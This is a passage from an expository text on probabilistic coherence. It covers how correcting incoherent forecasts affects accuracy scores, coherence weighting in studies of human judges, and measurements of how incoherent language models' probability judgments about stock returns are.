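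Other replacements may also beat the original judgments in every case. Predd and colleagues' replacement, 0.6 for E and 0.9 for F, does so but guarantees an improvement of only 0.035. In general, if someone proposes judgments q instead of c, the expected improvement under the corrected probabilities is |p − c|² − |q − c|², so at least one outcome brings no more than that. The squared distance |p − c|² is therefore the largest improvement anyone can guarantee, and only the nearest coherent judgments achieve it. If p is already coherent, c equals p and the expected improvement is −|q − p|², so no other judgments are guaranteed to do even as well as p.

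### How much accuracy a given distance can buy

Because the gain depends on the square of the distance, halving the distance cuts the gain to a quarter. Averaged over the questions, the guaranteed reduction in Brier score is the square of the root-mean-square change in the probabilities. A root-mean-square change of 0.1 guarantees a reduction of 0.01, and a change of 0.01 guarantees only 0.0001. Adjusting mildly incoherent forecasts should therefore make almost no difference to their Brier score, even if the forecasts are very inaccurate.

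Moving to the nearest coherent judgments does not improve false judgments that are already coherent, because it leaves them unchanged. It can also do little for incoherent ones. If a forecaster gives A 0.99, B 0.05 and C 0.02, the adjustment moves these judgments to 0.97, 0.03 and 0. If C then wins, the total squared error falls only from 1.9430 to 1.9418. Kato points out that an error in a coherent belief cannot be detected from the answers, however large it is.

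The guarantee also compares a forecaster only with a corrected version of itself, so it doesn't show that the more coherent of two forecasters is more accurate.

### Accuracy as an argument for coherence

De Finetti also gave a definition of coherence that uses squared error instead of bets. A person states some probabilities and receives a penalty equal to their total squared error. The probabilities are coherent if no alternative set would have a smaller penalty in every possible outcome. This definition is equivalent to the one based on Dutch books, and *Dominating countably many forecasts* (Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane, 2014) reports that the equivalence also holds for a large class of other penalties.

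In 1998 the philosopher James Joyce turned this kind of result into an argument about rationality. He assumed that credences should be judged by how close they are to the truth, and that a rational person would not hold credences if some alternative were certain to be closer. All incoherent sets of credences, and only those, have such an alternative, so rational credences must be coherent. De Bona and Staffel (2021) note in *Updating Incoherent Credences* that some philosophers prefer this argument to Dutch book arguments because it doesn't involve money.

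The guarantee depends on how one measures closeness to the truth. Suppose the penalty were the absolute error instead of its square. Giving each of the three candidates a probability of one third is coherent, and the penalty is 2/3 + 1/3 + 1/3, or 1.33, whoever wins. Giving all three zero is incoherent, but the penalty is always lower, at 1. Defenders of the accuracy argument therefore need a reason to reject absolute error, and they usually argue that it rewards people for misreporting their beliefs. Predd and colleagues calculate that someone who believes an event is 60% likely expects a penalty of 0.48 for saying 0.6 and 0.47 for saying 0.65.

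A score, such as the Brier score, is proper if people minimize their expected penalty by stating the probability they believe. Dennis Lindley showed in 1982 that, for a broad class of scores, a forecast becomes coherent after a suitable transformation of its numbers if and only if no other forecast has a lower penalty in every possible outcome. Predd and colleagues prove a simpler result that needs no transformation. For any continuous proper score, every incoherent forecast has a higher penalty than some coherent forecast in every possible outcome, and no forecast has a lower penalty than a coherent one in every outcome.

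Their proof follows the same steps as the one for squared error, but each score has its own measure of distance. If the probability is y and the forecaster states x, the distance is the extra penalty the forecaster should expect for not stating y. For squared error this is (x − y)², as calculated in the first section. *How to quantify the coherence of a set of beliefs* (2024) gives conditions under which exactly one coherent set is nearest by such a measure.

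The logarithmic score gives a penalty of −log p if an event happens and −log(1 − p) if it doesn't. Under its measure of distance, the nearest coherent judgments to 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3 are about 0.427, 0.332 and 0.242. These are also the trader's best prices in the logarithmic market that Paleka and colleagues use. The trader's guaranteed profit of 0.029 equals the guaranteed fall in the total penalty from moving to these judgments. An incoherence score of this kind therefore also measures the improvement in accuracy that the forecaster is certain to be missing.

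Still, the accuracy argument shows only that something is wrong with 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3 as a set. It doesn't show that 0.433 is a better judgment of A's chances than 0.5.

### Single questions can get worse

If A wins, the squared error for A rises by 0.071, from 0.25 to 0.321, but the errors for B and C fall by 0.049 and 0.036, so the total error still falls. A reader who cares only about A would have been better off with the original forecast. Andrews and Sarkar therefore describe this kind of improvement as "on average across events".

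Kato proves that no other method avoids the problem. If a rule changes the forecaster's answers to a question without using outcomes, and the question's answer isn't already certain, then under some possible pattern of outcomes the rule makes the expected Brier score for that question worse. This is because the original answer might have been right. If A's chance really is 0.5, changing the forecast from 0.5 to 0.433 raises the expected squared error by 0.067², or 0.0044. A's chance could be 0.5 even though the forecasts are incoherent, because the chances could be 0.5 for A, 0.3 for B and 0.2 for C, with the forecaster wrong only about B and C.

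Expecting an improvement on A requires an assumption about where the mistakes are. Suppose the three judgments differ from the true probabilities by independent errors that average zero and have the same variance. As long as no probability hits zero, subtracting a third of the excess from each judgment then removes a third of its expected squared error. But if A's judgment is much more reliable than the others, an equal split can make it worse. Giving that judgment more weight, as in the previous section, reduces this risk.

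Calibration is easier to improve than the Brier score. Kato considers a forecaster who says 0.25 half the time and 0.75 the other half, about an event that happens exactly when the forecast is 0.25. Always saying 0.5, the average forecast, would reduce the calibration error from 0.75 to zero. More generally, replacing all the answers to one question with their average can never raise this error, but it discards whatever the forecaster knew about individual cases. If the forecasts in Kato's example had been calibrated, averaging them would have raised the expected Brier score by 0.0625.

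### When the guarantee fails

The proof assumes that the actual outcome is in the coherent set, which can be false if the list of possible outcomes is wrong. For example, an AI might give three candidates probabilities of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.1 of winning. If a researcher wrongly believes that one of them must win, the adjustment raises these to 0.467, 0.367 and 0.167. If one of the three wins, the total squared error falls by 0.0133, but if a fourth candidate wins, the error rises from 0.26 to 0.38. The adjustment therefore reduces the error on average only if the fourth candidate's chance of winning is below 10%, but the original judgments implied a chance of 20%.

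Leaving out a relation that does hold is much safer. The actual outcome is still in the coherent set, so the adjustment can't raise the total error, though the guaranteed gain may be smaller. When it's unclear whether a list of alternatives is complete, it's safer to add "something else" to the list.

Adjusting many questions but scoring only some of them can also increase the measured error. Suppose a model gives an event 0.5 and its negation 0.6, and a researcher asked about the negation only as a check. Adjustment changes the judgments to 0.45 and 0.55. If the event happens, the total error for the pair falls from 0.610 to 0.605, but the error on the original question rises from 0.25 to 0.3025. Similarly, if the adjustment gives some questions more weight than others, the guarantee applies to the total error with those same weights, and the unweighted average error can rise.

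The scoring rule has to match the adjustment as well. In the previous section, least squares moved 0.9, 0.5 and 0.02 to 0.7, 0.3 and 0. If C wins, this adjustment reduces the total squared error from 2.02 to 1.58, but it makes the logarithmic penalty infinite because the forecaster now gives C zero probability. Anyone who plans to use the logarithmic score should adjust with the distance measure that corresponds to it, or at least keep the probabilities away from zero.

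Kato gives a similar example for calibration. Exactly one of three labels is correct each time. A predictor always gives them probabilities of 0.6, 0.6 and 0.1, but their true frequencies are 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2. Least squares changes the answers to 0.5, 0.5 and 0. The average squared gap between answers and frequencies falls from 0.057 to 0.047, but the average absolute gap rises from 0.167 to 0.200. Many calibration studies report the absolute gap, so adjustment could make a predictor worse by their measure. The adjusted answers would also pass every coherence test, which makes the remaining error harder to notice.

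The proof fails at its first step for conditional probabilities, because the straight line from the nearest coherent judgments to the outcome can pass outside the coherent set. In the earlier nomination example, a forecaster gives 0.5 to the nomination, 0.6 to the presidency given the nomination, and 0.4 to both. The nearest coherent judgments by least squares are about 0.538, 0.632 and 0.340. If the candidate wins both contests, moving to these judgments raises the total squared error from 0.770 to 0.784.

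Better coherent judgments do exist. The trader's best prices from the logarithmic market, 0.535, 0.652 and 0.348, reduce the total squared error to 0.763 if the candidate wins the nomination, whatever happens afterwards. If the candidate isn't nominated, the conditional question isn't scored, and the total falls from 0.410 to 0.407. *Subjective probability, trivalent logics and compound conditionals* (2023) sets out the general theory, in which the penalty for a conditional question is zero when its condition fails. Under this rule, the penalty and betting definitions of coherence still agree, but the nearest coherent judgments by ordinary least squares may not be an improvement when some questions are conditional.

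### Moving part of the way

People can rarely make all their credences coherent, so philosophers have asked whether getting closer to coherence helps. Moving a fraction λ of the way to the nearest coherent judgments reduces total squared error by at least (2λ − λ²) times the squared distance between the original judgments and the coherent ones. Moving halfway therefore guarantees three quarters of the reduction guaranteed by moving all the way. For the three candidates, moving halfway changes the probabilities to 0.467, 0.367 and 0.267 and reduces the total error by 0.01.

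De Bona and Staffel (2017), in *Graded Incoherence for Accuracy-Firsters*, show that the same holds for other suitable pairs of scores and distances. The score must be continuous, proper, additive over questions, and convex, which means that the average of two forecasts never has a higher penalty than the average of their penalties. The distance must be the one that corresponds to the score. Fully adjusted judgments then have a lower penalty than the original ones in every outcome, and so does any mixture of the two, because the score is convex.

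Staffel prefers to measure the practical harm of incoherence by the largest sure loss when the stake on each event can be at most 1. This loss equals the smallest total change in the probabilities that would make them coherent. But De Bona and Staffel (2021) point out that no proper score has total change as its measure of distance, so the smallest change that protects against Dutch books may not improve accuracy.

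Suppose a model answers three wordings of the same question with 0.2, 0.2 and 0.8. Minimizing the total absolute change moves the last answer to 0.2. This removes the Dutch book, but if the event happens, the total squared error rises from 1.32 to 1.92. Minimizing the sum of squared changes instead moves all three answers to their average, 0.4, and in that case the error falls to 1.08.

In *Why Be (Approximately) Coherent?* (2018), De Bona and Staffel argue that a person can choose which coherent judgments to move towards for the sake of accuracy and still become less vulnerable to Dutch books along the way. Moving straight towards any coherent judgments reduces the sure loss at least in proportion, so halfway there the loss is at most half as large. With the three wordings, choosing for accuracy means moving towards 0.4. When exactly one of the judged outcomes must occur, the two aims may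 not conflict. For the judgments 0.4, 0.4 and 0.1, adding 0.033 to each is the least-squares adjustment, and no other adjustment that makes them coherent has a smaller total change.

This result covers only movement towards particular coherent judgments, and someone who becomes less incoherent in another way may lose accuracy. In *Degrees of incoherence, Dutch bookability & guidance value*, Konek questions the practical half of the argument, because being hard to exploit is a small part of what makes credences useful for decisions. A person who is certain of a falsehood is immune to Dutch books and will still choose badly. Konek would instead score credences by how well they guide action, and finds that moving towards coherence can improve both accuracy and guidance if the scoring rules for the two are similar enough.

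## Coherence adjustment and weighting in studies of human judgment

Moving a person's judgments to the nearest coherent set always reduces their total squared error, but only experiments can show by how much for real people. Researchers can also use the distance moved when averaging several people's estimates, by giving more weight to those who were closer to coherence. This weighting often improves the average but is not guaranteed to.

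### From one judge to a panel

In 1979 Dennis Lindley, Amos Tversky and Rex Brown considered how to reconcile one person's inconsistent probabilities. According to *Scalable Algorithms for Aggregating Disparate Forecasts of Probability*, by Predd, Kulkarni and colleagues, the three treated the stated probabilities as noisy observations of an underlying coherent set. If the errors are independent and all follow the same bell curve, they become less likely as the sum of their squares rises. The coherent set that makes the stated probabilities most likely is then the one closest to them by least squares. This is a reason to prefer least squares to other corrections, but only if the person really has coherent probabilities underneath the noise.

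In 2006, Daniel Osherson and Moshe Vardi extended the idea to panels of judges (the people who supply the estimates). They pooled all the judges' estimates and found the coherent probabilities with the smallest total squared difference from them, a method they called the coherent approximation principle. If every judge is coherent and answers every question, the result is the ordinary average, because the average for each event has the smallest total squared difference from the judges' estimates, and an average of coherent judgments is itself coherent.

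The result can differ from the ordinary average when judges are incoherent or skip questions. In an example from Predd and colleagues, each of three judges assesses only two of three events:

| Event | Alice | Bob | Chris | Average | Nearest coherent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First event happens | 0.75 | 0.60 | – | 0.675 | 0.675 |
| Second event happens | 0.20 | – | 0 | 0.10 | 0.15 |
| Both happen | – | 0.40 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.15 |

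Every judge is coherent, yet the averages give 0.2 to both events happening and only 0.1 to the second one happening at all.

Finding the exact answer is NP-hard, meaning no known method is fast in every case. Even checking whether a list is coherent can require working out whether several complicated logical statements can all be true together. Osherson and Vardi used simulated annealing, a random search that gradually settles on a good answer, but it took many hours for panels of a reasonable size.

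Predd and colleagues found a much faster method, which relies on people usually judging fairly simple combinations of events. Their algorithm divides the judgments into small groups of related events and cycles through them repeatedly, using least squares to make one group coherent at a time. No step can move the judgments further from any fully coherent set of probabilities. The actual outcome, written as ones and zeros, is one such set, so no step can raise the total squared error. Stopping early therefore can't leave the judgments less accurate by this measure than they were at the start.

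The shortcut can miss conflicts that involve several groups at once. Suppose a judge gives each of three events a probability of 0.5 and gives each pair a probability of 0 of happening together. The judgments about any two events are consistent, so checking the events in pairs finds nothing wrong. But the three probabilities add up to 1.5, and the total can't exceed 1 for events that never happen together.

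*Aggregating Probabilistic Forecasts from Incoherent and Abstaining Experts* (Predd, Osherson and colleagues, 2008) deals with panels whose members give incoherent forecasts and skip questions. *Aggregating Large Sets of Probabilistic Forecasts by Weighted Coherent Adjustment* (Wang, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2011) covers larger panels and gives more weight to more trustworthy forecasts. *The Wisdom of the Coherent* (Collins, Mandel and colleagues, 2023) reports that weighting by coherence improved the accuracy of group forecasts about sports and the economy in 2008, and that Wang and colleagues extended the method to US presidential elections.

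### How coherence weighting works

Coherence weighting requires only two or more logically related answers from each judge, whereas most ways of deciding whom to trust require a record of past forecasts or an extra test. In *Aggregating incoherent agents who disagree*, Pettigrew (2017) gives an example in which two experts, Amira and Benito, judge whether the next flu pandemic will occur in 2019.

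1. Ask each judge for related probabilities. Amira gives 0.5 to the claim and 0.1 to its negation. Benito gives them 0.2 and 0.6.
2. Adjust each judge's answers separately. Amira's add up to 0.6, so each rises by 0.2, to 0.7 and 0.3. Benito's add up to 0.8, so each rises by 0.1, to 0.3 and 0.7. The Euclidean distances are 0.283 for Amira and 0.141 for Benito.
3. Turn each distance d into a weight that falls as d rises. Wang and colleagues use e^(−βd), where β is a tuning parameter that the researcher picks. With β = 5, Amira's weight is 0.243 and Benito's is 0.493.
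4. Average the adjusted answers with these weights. For the claim, this gives (0.243 × 0.7 + 0.493 × 0.3) / (0.243 + 0.493), or 0.432. The negation gets 0.568.

With β = 0, the judges count equally and the answer is 0.5. It falls to 0.486 with β = 1 and 0.378 with β = 10. With β = 100, it is 0.300 because Amira's weight is nearly zero.

Other functions weight judges differently using the same distances. One subtracts a judge's distance from the largest distance in the group, divides the result by that largest distance, and raises it to the power β. The least coherent judge always gets a weight of zero, so with only two judges, Amira's judgments have no effect. Another function uses the judge's rank. With β = 1, the second most coherent judge gets half the weight of the most coherent one, even if their distances are almost equal.

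Adjustment, averaging and weighting each change the total squared error:

| Estimate | Error if the claim is true | Error if it is false |
|---|---|---|
| Original answers, mean error of the two judges | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| Adjusted answers, mean error of the two judges | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| Equal average of adjusted answers | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Weighted average of adjusted answers, β = 5 | 0.65 | 0.37 |

Adjustment reduces the error by 0.05 in both cases. Averaging reduces it by another 0.08, because the squared error of an average is never higher than the average of the squared errors. Weighting reduces the error if the claim is false and increases it if the claim is true. It reduces error in the long run only if more coherent judges tend to be more accurate, which an experiment has to establish.

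### What people gain from adjustment and weighting

*Probabilistic Coherence Weighting for Optimizing Expert Forecasts* (Karvetski, Olson and colleagues, 2013) combined coherence adjustment with weighting and improved on simple averaging by up to 30%. In two experiments, 58 psychology undergraduates judged four statements on each of 60 topics. When the topic was the first person on the moon, for example, they gave the probabilities that it was Neil Armstrong, that it was not Armstrong, that it was Buzz Aldrin, and that it was either Armstrong or Aldrin. Thirty students judged one statement on every topic before judging a second on any of them. The other 28 judged all four statements on a topic in a row.

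Some people say 0.5 when they mean that they have no idea, and the paper calls the surplus of such answers the "fifty–fifty blip". A student who gives 0.5 to both "Armstrong" and "not Armstrong" is coherent on that pair. The most effective version of the method therefore ignored negations and used only the rule that the probabilities for Armstrong and Aldrin must add up to the probability for "one or the other". A student who says 0.5 to all three is 0.289 away from coherence, so their answers get less weight.

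Collins and colleagues reanalyzed these data to isolate the effect of weighting. After adjusting everyone's answers, they compared weighted averages with unweighted averages in simulated groups of up to 100 people. At best, weighting reduced the average absolute error by 21.4%. When related questions were far apart, every weighting method beat the unweighted average in all the simulated groups of 11.

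The 21.4% is the best result from many combinations of group size, weighting function and β. It used groups of 100 drawn with repetition from about 30 students, and a β of 100, so the averages depended heavily on a few very coherent people. The choice of absolute error also matters, because strong weighting tends to select people who are both coherent and certain. People can lower their expected absolute error by overstating their confidence, but not their expected Brier score. Karvetski and colleagues used the Brier score, so this can't explain the benefit they found.

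Weighting was less useful with intelligence analysts. Fifty British analysts with an average of 14 months in the job read about a detainee from a fictional region where four tribes made up 5%, 20%, 30% and 45% of the population. They learned how common twelve traits were in each tribe and which ones the detainee had, then judged the probability that he belonged to each tribe. Half of them used the Analysis of Competing Hypotheses, a technique that intelligence agencies teach for comparing explanations. The four probabilities added up to 1.77 on average for analysts who used the technique and 1.54 for the others.

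If the traits are treated as independent, the correct answers by Bayes' theorem are 0.08, 0.15, 0.46 and 0.31. The analysts' average absolute error was 0.23. Adjustment reduced it by 35%, to 0.15, and the less coherent group improved more. Averaging all fifty adjusted sets of answers reduced the error further, to 0.09. Coherence weighting was slightly less accurate than an equal average.

Adjustment reduced the error of randomly generated probabilities from 0.33 to 0.21, about the same proportion as the 35% fall for the analysts. This made the random numbers slightly more accurate than the analysts' original answers. Giving each tribe a probability of 0.25 would have had an error of 0.135, lower than that of the average analyst after adjustment. So a large gain from adjustment mostly shows how far the answers were from coherence, not whether the judge knew anything. The analysts did know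 something, because averaging more analysts' answers steadily improved the ranking of the four tribes, while averaging more random answers did not.

Dividing each analyst's answers by their total, instead of using least squares, would have reduced the average error to 0.13. This comparison involves only one set of correct probabilities, so it doesn't show which correction is better in general.

Fan, Budescu and colleagues (2019), in *Improving Accuracy by Coherence Weighting of Direct and Ratio Probability Judgments*, asked for some probabilities directly and derived others from relative judgments. For example, if a judge says A is twice as likely as B, and exactly one of them must happen, A gets 2/3 and B gets 1/3. The questions included real forecasts and events with known probabilities. Adjustment improved accuracy in every case. The benefit of weighting depended on how the probabilities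 were elicited and on the weighting function, and it was weaker on unrelated questions than on the questions used to calculate the weights.

Weighting helped most in four experiments with 2,858 participants, which Collins and colleagues also reanalyzed. It reduced the average absolute error by up to 38.0% compared with an unweighted average of the adjusted answers. The participants read about an island with two species of turtle that look identical but tend to carry different forms of two genes. Some were told how common each species was and how often it carried each form, and estimated how common each form was and how likely a turtle with that form was to belong to a given species. Others were given the second set of probabilities and estimated the first.

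Weighting could also favor poor answers in this task. Four participants answered 0.5 to everything, which happened to be coherent but was far from correct. Larger groups were more likely to include one of them, and with the strongest weighting that person could dominate the average. As a result, some groups of 100 did slightly worse than groups of 25.

### Does coherence reveal knowledge, numerical skill or care?

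Collins and colleagues propose two explanations for the success of coherence weighting, and think that most tasks involve some of each. In the turtle experiments, participants needed Bayes' theorem to be both coherent and correct, so coherence was part of what made an answer accurate. They call this the causal route. On the moon question, someone who knows who landed first will answer coherently without trying, because a set of correct answers is always coherent. Coherence therefore helps to identify the people who know, even though knowing the rules of probability doesn't reveal who landed first. They call this the diagnostic route.

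Four imaginary judges show how the diagnostic route works and how it can fail:

| Judge | Armstrong | Aldrin | Either | Distance | Weight, β = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knows the answer | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Guesses each time | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.115 | 0.32 |
| Always says 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.289 | 0.06 |
| Is certain it was Aldrin | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

If only the first three take part, weighting raises the group's probability for Armstrong from 0.62 to 0.87. If the fourth joins them, weighting raises it only from 0.47 to 0.50, because a confident mistake can be as close to coherence as knowledge is. The method therefore depends on more people knowing the answer than being certain of the same wrong one.

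The data from the 58 students support this explanation. Weighting worked better when related questions were far apart. A student who sees the questions together can make the numbers add up without knowing anything about the moon landing. With sixty topics in between, few people remember what they said, but those who know the answer are still coherent. The result would be odd if coherence mainly reflected skill with probabilities, since a skilled student would find it easier to be consistent when the questions came together.

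Collins and colleagues also weighted the students on each topic by their average distance from coherence on the other 59 topics. This produced small and uneven gains when related questions were asked far apart, and almost none when they were asked together. If coherence mainly reflected how careful or good with numbers the students were, these weights should have worked at least as well as weights based on the topic itself, because they use far more answers. The result suggests that whether someone knows about the moon landing is a poor guide to what they know about other subjects.

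Numerical skill matters more when the questions require it. In the turtle experiments, coherence on one type of probability helped predict accuracy on another, since both relied on Bayes' theorem. The intelligence analysts also had all the information they needed, yet weighting them didn't help, probably because their four answers only had to add up to 1, which is possible without understanding the evidence. General evidence about numerical skill is limited. *The role of ANS acuity and numeracy for the calibration* cites only two earlier studies of whether people who are better with numbers are more coherent, and their results conflict.

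Mellers, Baker and colleagues (2017), in *How generalizable is good judgment?*, compared superforecasters with ordinary forecasters and undergraduates. The superforecasters were the top 2% of participants in geopolitical forecasting tournaments sponsored by the research arm of US intelligence. In one survey, 67 superforecasters, 90 ordinary forecasters and 186 undergraduates worked on five problems that required Bayes' theorem. On a problem about cracks in engine parts, 46% of superforecasters were right, against 19% of ordinary forecasters and 6% of undergraduates. On an easier one about HIV tests, the figures were 78%, 49% and 44%.

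These results show that very accurate forecasters are better at probability puzzles, but not that their forecasts were more coherent, because Mellers and colleagues didn't check whether the forecasts were consistent with one another. When superforecasters got a puzzle wrong, their answers were usually about as far off as other people's wrong answers. This suggests that more of them knew the rule, not that they all had a better feel for probabilities. They also had more education than most people, scored higher on intelligence tests and worked in teams, so the comparison can't show why they were more accurate.

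The best evidence for a link between coherence and accuracy that goes beyond knowledge comes from a study of poker. *Clarifying the relationship between coherence and accuracy in probability judgments* (Zhu, Newall and colleagues, 2022) studied 45 people who had never played, 37 occasional players and 186 experts recruited from a forum for professional players. Participants estimated how often, in 1,000 deals, three cards would fit various descriptions, such as all having the same suit, exactly two sharing a suit, or all having different suits. The correct probabilities for these three outcomes are about 5%, 55% and 40%. Exactly one of them must happen in each deal, so the distance between 1 and the sum of a participant's three probabilities measures incoherence. Participants also answered the same questions about colored balls in an urn.

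Zhu and colleagues measured coherence and accuracy on different questions because the two are correlated when measured on the same answers, even if the respondents know nothing. Answers that happen to be near the truth are also nearly coherent. In an older study, 35 students forecast snooker matches, and the more coherent students were more accurate. When Zhu and colleagues replaced the students' answers with random numbers, coherence and accuracy still had correlations of 0.19 and 0.24 on two of the three measures of coherence. The third measure did not have this bias, and on it the correlation for the real students was 0.39.

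The poker study had six sets of questions, which allowed 30 comparisons between coherence on one set and accuracy on another. The correlation was positive and statistically significant in 25 comparisons for people who had never played, 16 for occasional players and 27 for experts. None was significantly negative. Experts were more coherent and more accurate than the others, but experience doesn't seem to explain the correlations within each group, because controlling for how often people had played in the past year, or for how well they understood gambling, hardly changed them.

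Zhu and colleagues suggest that people with more mental capacity or motivation are both more coherent and more accurate. Care is a plausible explanation, but they didn't measure capacity or motivation directly. The experts may also have been unusually motivated, since only 306 of the 906 people who opened the survey on the forum finished it.

This finding seems to conflict with the weak results for coherence on other topics in the student data. The type of question probably explains the difference. All the poker questions require the same kind of estimate, so general ability or effort affects every answer. General-knowledge questions depend on separate facts, and trying harder won't help someone who never learned the fact.

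Some earlier studies found no link between coherence and accuracy. In one, 125 economists estimated four probabilities about prostate cancer, and the correlation between coherence and accuracy was −0.06. Zhu and colleagues simulated this study with a model in which people base each estimate on a small number of imagined cases. The model predicted a correlation of only about 0.09, which the study had a 21% chance of detecting. If the model is right, the economists' results are weak evidence against a link.

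### Which conditions carry over to language models

Adjustment guarantees a gain for a language model under the same conditions as for a person, such as having a correct list of possible outcomes. Researchers can also collect related judgments from a model easily, whereas the students each had to answer 240 questions.

A model queried in separate sessions resembles the students whose related questions were far apart, except that it has no access to its earlier answers, so it can't deliberately make them add up. If its answers are coherent anyway, it may know the subject, but it may also be repeating the same false claim with certainty in every session. It could also be giving a default answer, such as 0.5. Researchers can guard against this as Karvetski and colleagues did, by testing a coherence rule that the default answer violates. The causal route is still possible when each question contains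 all the relevant information, because a model can then apply Bayes' theorem correctly in every session without seeing its other answers.

Explanations based on how carefully people answer are harder to apply to AI models. People get bored or tired during a long survey, and some try harder than others. A new session with a model starts without any of this. The closest equivalent may be how much a model reasons before it answers, but researchers can usually hold that fairly constant across questions.

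Coherence weighting also needs a panel of judges. Twenty runs of one model are a poor substitute for twenty people, because every run comes from the same training and can repeat the same mistake. Averaging the runs reduces the variation between them but leaves any shared error in place. Several different models come closer to a panel, although they may have learned the same errors from similar text.

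With a single model, researchers could instead compare how far its judgments are from coherence on different topics, and trust it less on topics where they are further from coherence. The human experiments offer little guidance on this because they mostly compared different people on the same questions. Finding that more coherent people tend to be more accurate doesn't show that any one person is more accurate on the topics where they are more coherent.

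## How far language models' probabilities are from coherence

Some language models are about a hundred times more coherent than others. When Andrews and Sarkar asked 15 models the same 14 questions about stock returns, the average arbitrage profit ranged from 0.002 for the most coherent model to 0.199 for the least. Coherence also depends heavily on how the questions are asked. An irrelevant remark in the prompt can make the most coherent of these models about ten times less coherent, and showing that model all the questions at once makes it almost perfectly coherent.

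Earlier work found incoherence in much weaker models. Betz and Richardson (2023), in *Probabilistic coherence, logical consistency, and Bayesian learning*, trained small models on an artificial language and found that their probabilities broke several rules at first but became more coherent after further training on text the models had generated. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, found strong violations by GPT-4 on 11% of event-and-negation pairs and 59% of question sets that tested Bayes' rule.

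### Fifteen models and 14 questions

Andrews and Sarkar picked 50 trading days between August and December 2025 and two stocks for each day, for a total of 100 stock-days. For each stock-day, they showed a model the stock's previous 60 daily returns, without the company's name, and asked how likely the next day's return was to fall in various ranges. The four basic ranges, in units of the stock's recent standard deviation, were below −1, from −1 to 0, from 0 to 1, and 1 or more. The model judged 14 events, which were the four single ranges, the six pairs and the four triples. Each question was asked in a new session, so the model couldn't see its other answers. Andrews and Sarkar collected 365,100 answers across all the variations described below.

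The most coherent model was GPT-OSS-120B, whose weights OpenAI released publicly in August 2025. Its average arbitrage profit was 0.0021, which corresponds to a change of about 0.2 percentage points in at least one probability. The profit was below 0.001 on 52 of the 100 stock-days, but six stock-days with profits of at least 0.01 pulled the average up. Rounding doesn't explain these small profits, because the models answered to four decimal places, which could create a profit of at most 0.00005.

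Mistral Small 3.2 had the highest average profit, 0.1994. That is as incoherent as giving both an event and its negation a probability of 0.7, and only a little better than the 0.25 a model would get by answering 0.5 to all 14 questions.

One of the less coherent sets of answers, which came up earlier, shows where such a profit comes from. The model gave 0.4000 and 0.3833 to the ranges from −1 to 0 and from 0 to 1, but 0.8167 to the two combined, which is 0.0334 more than their sum. With a third of a bet on each event, the bettor makes the same profit wherever the return falls:

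| Next day's return | Bet on −1 to 0 | Bet on 0 to 1 | Sale of −1 to 1 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 to 0 | +0.2000 | −0.1278 | −0.0611 | +0.0111 |
| 0 to 1 | −0.1333 | +0.2056 | −0.0611 | +0.0111 |
| Anything else | −0.1333 | −0.1278 | +0.2722 | +0.0111 |

The profit is a third of the gap because the correction can be split evenly among three answers. Raising the first two by 0.0111 and lowering the third by the same amount makes them coherent. The bettor could not make a larger profit by using the other 11 answers for that stock-day.

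The models differed much less in accuracy than in coherence. Their average Brier scores ranged from 0.1966 to 0.2157, and only 32 of the 105 pairs of models differed significantly in Brier score, compared with 101 in arbitrage profit. The rankings by Brier score and by arbitrage profit still largely agreed, with a rank correlation of 0.91, where 1 would mean the same order.

The Brier scores fall in a narrow range largely because daily returns are hard to predict. A forecaster who gave each of the four ranges a probability of 0.25 would be perfectly coherent and would score 0.214 whatever happened, which is slightly better than the least accurate model. If returns followed a bell curve, a forecaster who knew the exact probabilities could still expect a score of about 0.205. Real returns tend to bunch more tightly around zero, which allows slightly lower scores, but nobody can predict the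 next day's return well enough to score far below 0.205. No similar limit keeps a model from reaching an arbitrage profit of zero. On questions with more predictable answers, accuracy might vary as much as coherence does.

### Connected questions expose more incoherence

The same model can look coherent or incoherent depending on the questions. A model that always answers 0.5 gets a perfect score on events and their negations, but its answers on the four ranges add up to 2, which allows an arbitrage profit of 0.25.

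Andrews and Sarkar tested this with pairs of stocks. GPT-OSS-120B answered the usual 14 questions about each stock and 16 more about both, such as whether stock A would fall by more than one standard deviation while stock B rose by less than one. Adding the 16 joint questions raised the average profit by 0.0024, which is larger than the model's usual score.

Adding events can never lower the arbitrage profit, so some increase was likely anyway. Andrews and Sarkar therefore also compared sets of equal size, each with the four ranges for stock A and four joint events. In a "linked" set, the joint events pair one range for A with each of the four ranges for B, so their probabilities must add up to the probability of that range for A. In a "dispersed" set, each joint event involves a different range for A. Coherence then mainly requires that no joint event be more likely than the range it belongs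 to, which is a much looser constraint. The average profit was 0.0010 higher for the linked sets than for the dispersed sets. A similar comparison using two days instead of two stocks gave a difference of 0.0021.

The linked sets contain an extra equation for the model's errors to violate, so this result doesn't show that the model reasons worse about linked events. The model answered each question in a separate session, with no information about which other questions the researchers would group with it for scoring.

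Coherence also depends on how difficult the questions are. Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, found that seven newer models passed almost all the simple checks and failed mainly when they had to infer something the question didn't state.

### Irrelevant remarks and extra information

Other content in the prompt can also make a model's answers less coherent. When the prompt included the returns of two stocks instead of one, GPT-OSS-120B's answers about the same 14 single-stock events became less coherent. Asking for a one-day return two, five or ten years ahead gave average profits of 0.0070 to 0.0080, nearly four times the usual score. Researchers can calculate these scores now, but they can't check the last of the forecasts until 2035.

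The largest effects came from remarks that should have made no difference. Andrews and Sarkar added one of seven notes from the user to every question. In some of these, the user mentioned having drunk coffee that morning, having a phone battery at 70%, or having invested 10% of their savings in the company. At least six of the seven notes made the model significantly less coherent. Coherence fell most when the user said they felt optimistic or wrote that "my gut says the probability is around 70%". Notes like these raised the arbitrage profit by up to about ten times.

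The note about a gut feeling was the same in every question, but it may have had this effect because it pulled every answer towards 0.7, including answers about events that can't happen together. Suppose a model's probabilities for the four ranges add up to 1, and each then moves a twentieth of the way to 0.7. They now add up to 1.09, and a bettor who sells a quarter of a bet on each makes 0.0225. That is about ten times GPT-OSS-120B's usual score, although no answer has moved by more than 0.035.

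Even if a user's optimism is evidence about the stock, the model should raise its probabilities for high returns and lower those for low returns, which would keep the full set of probabilities coherent.

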